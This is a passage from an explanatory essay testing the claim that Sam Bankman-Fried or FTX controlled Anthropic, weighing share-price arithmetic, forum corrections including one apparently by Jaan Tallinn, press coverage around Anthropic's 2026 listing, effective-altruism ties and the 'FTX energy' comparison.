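Share prices that later became public show how strange such a deal would have been. For $500 million to buy more than half of Anthropic, the company would have had to be worth less than $1 billion after the $580 million round, and so less than $420 million before it. With roughly 277 million shares before the round, that is about $1.52 a share. The Series A investors had paid $2.57 a few months earlier, so Bankman-Fried would have needed a discount of about 40% on their price. In fact, he paid far more per share than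 they did.

Kuhn later took a job at Anthropic, but he did not work there when he answered Ofer in mid-November 2022, so he was not defending his employer. *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic* announces that he has just finished as chief technology officer of Wave, a mobile-money company. It also discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, two weeks after his answer, so he was still at Wave when he gave it. He had probably already heard good things about Anthropic, since he writes that he first noticed the company because it employed so many people he admired. But his argument relied on how start-ups usually raise money, which anyone could check.

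Ten minutes after Kuhn, another user supplied the missing valuation, $4 billion, from a paywalled article. Robi Rahman used it to calculate that all the Series B investors together held about 14% of Anthropic. His estimate was slightly low, since Bankman-Fried's company alone turned out to hold 13.56%, but it was accurate enough to rule out a majority.

Rahman then asked what a stake of that size would give its next owner, and whether it came with a board seat. A user called Hadrian answered that this depended almost entirely on Anthropic's governing documents, and that the shares might have no votes at all. Amodei's later account supports that guess. Hadrian also predicted that the estate would find it very hard to recover anything like the full $500 million, but it recovered more than two and a half times that amount.

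Rahman's percentage and Hadrian's guess are separate objections to the claim, and either would be enough to defeat it.

The thread also mentioned a protection unrelated to FTX's shares, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Ofer quoted an interview in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the structure gave the company "more legal protections from shareholders" when the two conflicted. This would have helped Anthropic if an investor had sued it for neglecting profit, but an investor with most of the votes could still have replaced the board, so it is a weaker answer to Ofer than the other two.

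Ofer changed the title and added a note that FTX and Alameda did not seem likely to control Anthropic. The new title still suggests that control of Anthropic would pass to someone if FTX were liquidated. A person who saw only the title, in a list of posts or search results, could easily conclude that FTX controlled Anthropic, which the replies had just refuted.

### A correction from an early investor

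In 2025 a critic of Anthropic published an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, arguing that the company's founders had sped up the development of AI. A footnote listed Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the investors who had helped the founders start. This made Bankman-Fried look like one of the people who had set Anthropic up, though the essay didn't claim that any of the three investors controlled the company.

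One commenter corrected this, calling the correction a "nitpick". The commenter wrote that FTX had not taken part in the initial round and had bought "non-voting shares later, after the company was well on its way". The author agreed and rewrote the footnote. It now puts Moskovitz and Tallinn in the Series A and Bankman-Fried in the Series B "about a year later", with a note that his shares had no votes. The two rounds did close about a year apart, although Bankman-Fried had committed his money earlier.

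The commenter was almost certainly Tallinn. In the discussion, the essay's author wrote to the commenter about what might have happened "if Dustin and you had not funded Series A", the round that Tallinn led. Other people also invested in that round, so this remark alone doesn't identify Tallinn. But the commenter also treated questions about grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as questions about his own giving, and Tallinn is that fund's main donor.

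Tallinn's comment is better evidence than an ordinary forum reply because he also invested in the Series B, so he very likely saw the terms of the sale. He may have been repeating what Amodei told Big Technology that year, but he didn't need to rely on it. He owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in its reputation. But in the same comment he conceded that people who criticised him for investing in AI companies while worrying about AI had a fair point, which suggests he wasn't mainly trying to make Anthropic look good.

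Tallinn added that, as he understood it, the founders could have raised the money from venture capitalists but did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, they were already thinking about how much influence their investors would have when they raised the Series A, some months before they took Bankman-Fried's money.

### Press and politics up to the stock-market listing

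Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought Bankman-Fried's investment back into the news, mainly as a fortune that he and FTX's creditors had missed. Huxiu calls him Anthropic's largest early investor. In Grigera Naón's account of his interview with the *New York Times*, he complains about the sale of the shares. She does not report him claiming that he ever had a say in running the company, though by then he would have had little reason to play down his role.

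Interest continued into December. A German article, *The Altruists* (2026), is named after a Netflix series about the FTX fraud and covers what became of the Anthropic shares, which the series leaves out.

The real argument about control that autumn concerned the founders. Dina (2026), in *'Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth'*, reported that the seven co-founders wanted 50.1% of the votes after the listing, though each owned about 2% of the company. Their combined stake of about 14% was almost exactly the percentage that Bankman-Fried's company had bought in the Series B. Anthropic was creating a special share to give the founders a majority of the general votes, while Bankman-Fried's company got no votes with its stake.

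The strongest wording in political commentary is the title of Strom's (2026) piece for the conservative site HotAir, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. "Godfather" suggests a patron whom others owe something and perhaps obey, but nothing in the title refers to votes or directors. "Financial" is well founded, since Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money Anthropic had announced raising by April 2022. "Spiritual" is harder to defend, because Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI and started the company months before Bankman-Fried invested.

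### "FTX-backed", and the customers' money

Journalists call a company "FTX-backed" or "Amazon-backed" when it has taken that investor's money. "FTX-backed" is true of Anthropic in that sense, and it implies no more about control than "Amazon-backed" does.

The word "led" is easier to misread. On the day Ofer posted the question, Kahn (2022) wrote in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that Bankman-Fried had "led" Anthropic's Series B. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms of a round and invests the most. That role ends when the round closes, and it gives the investor no authority over the company beyond the rights its shares carry.

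Kahn was more worried about funding for AI safety research than about who ran Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's charitable FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to various causes, many of them in AI safety. Its leaders had just resigned, warning that it probably could not pay most of its existing grants. Researchers waiting for those grants still depended on FTX, whereas Anthropic had already issued shares in return for its $500 million. One person in the forum thread wondered whether that money had arrived, but the sale of the shares in 2024 leaves little doubt that it had.

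How much the backing mattered is debatable. Huxiu says the money supported Anthropic's early research, which is plausible for a company of about 40 people facing large computing bills. Tallinn believes that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, which would mean Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere.

The claim that FTX's customers unknowingly paid for the stake, which prosecutors made part of their case, is well supported and much more serious than the claim of control. The two claims were linked from the start, because the Bloomberg passage that Ofer quoted describes customers' money going to effective altruist causes and gives Anthropic as an example. But the source of the money affects only who should have owned the shares, not what rights they carried.

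### The movement they shared

Bankman-Fried and several of Anthropic's founders came out of the effective altruism movement, and people have argued about how willing the company is to admit it. When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about the movement in 2025, she said she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't "a theme of the organization".

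A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were weak, and listed many of them. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise, common among effective altruists, to donate part of one's income. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's largest funding organisations and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's biggest donors historically, all invested early in Anthropic.

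An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the quotations were misleading on their own. The employee wrote that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than the movement's own organisations, and added that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists.

The critic's case is stronger here, because the ties are numerous and easy to verify, but they don't show that Bankman-Fried directed the company. Effective altruism has no binding membership and no leader whom its adherents must obey. Two people can share its ideas and give to the same charities but disagree about how to run a business, and Amodei apparently disagreed with Bankman-Fried enough to keep him off the board.

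One item on the critic's list does concern control. In 2025 the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to choose most of Anthropic's directors, included Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two others, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, had links to GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the effective altruism movement. Someone who thinks effective altruists have too much power over Anthropic could reasonably cite these ties. But the trust's power to choose directors doesn't come from the shares Bankman-Fried bought.

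### "FTX energy"

The comparison with FTX reached its largest audience in March 2026. A technology commentator called Lukas posted a thread on X about why Anthropic made him uneasy despite the quality of its models. TokenPost's *Elon Musk Suggests Anthropic Has “FTX Energy” Amid AI Rivalry* gives his reasons as polished branding, "genius nerd" founders and the company's habit of presenting itself as the responsible one in its industry. Bankman-Fried had cultivated a similar image before FTX collapsed. Elon Musk agreed with the thread, as U.Today's *Musk Believes Anthropic Has SBF Vibes* (2026) reported on 1 March.

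The comparison is partly fair, since both companies had founders influenced by effective altruism and both asked the public to trust their good intentions. But a resemblance doesn't show that FTX controlled Anthropic, and FTX had been bankrupt for more than three years when Lukas wrote. If the thread is meant to suggest that Anthropic might be hiding a fraud, a similar style is poor evidence of that too. FTX's fraud was spending money that customers had deposited for safekeeping, while Anthropic sells access to software and holds no comparable deposits.

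Musk was also a competitor, as the founder of xAI, which makes the Grok models. By November 2026 Anthropic had also become a customer of his company SpaceX, agreeing to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That gives Musk leverage over Anthropic as a supplier, which Bankman-Fried never had.
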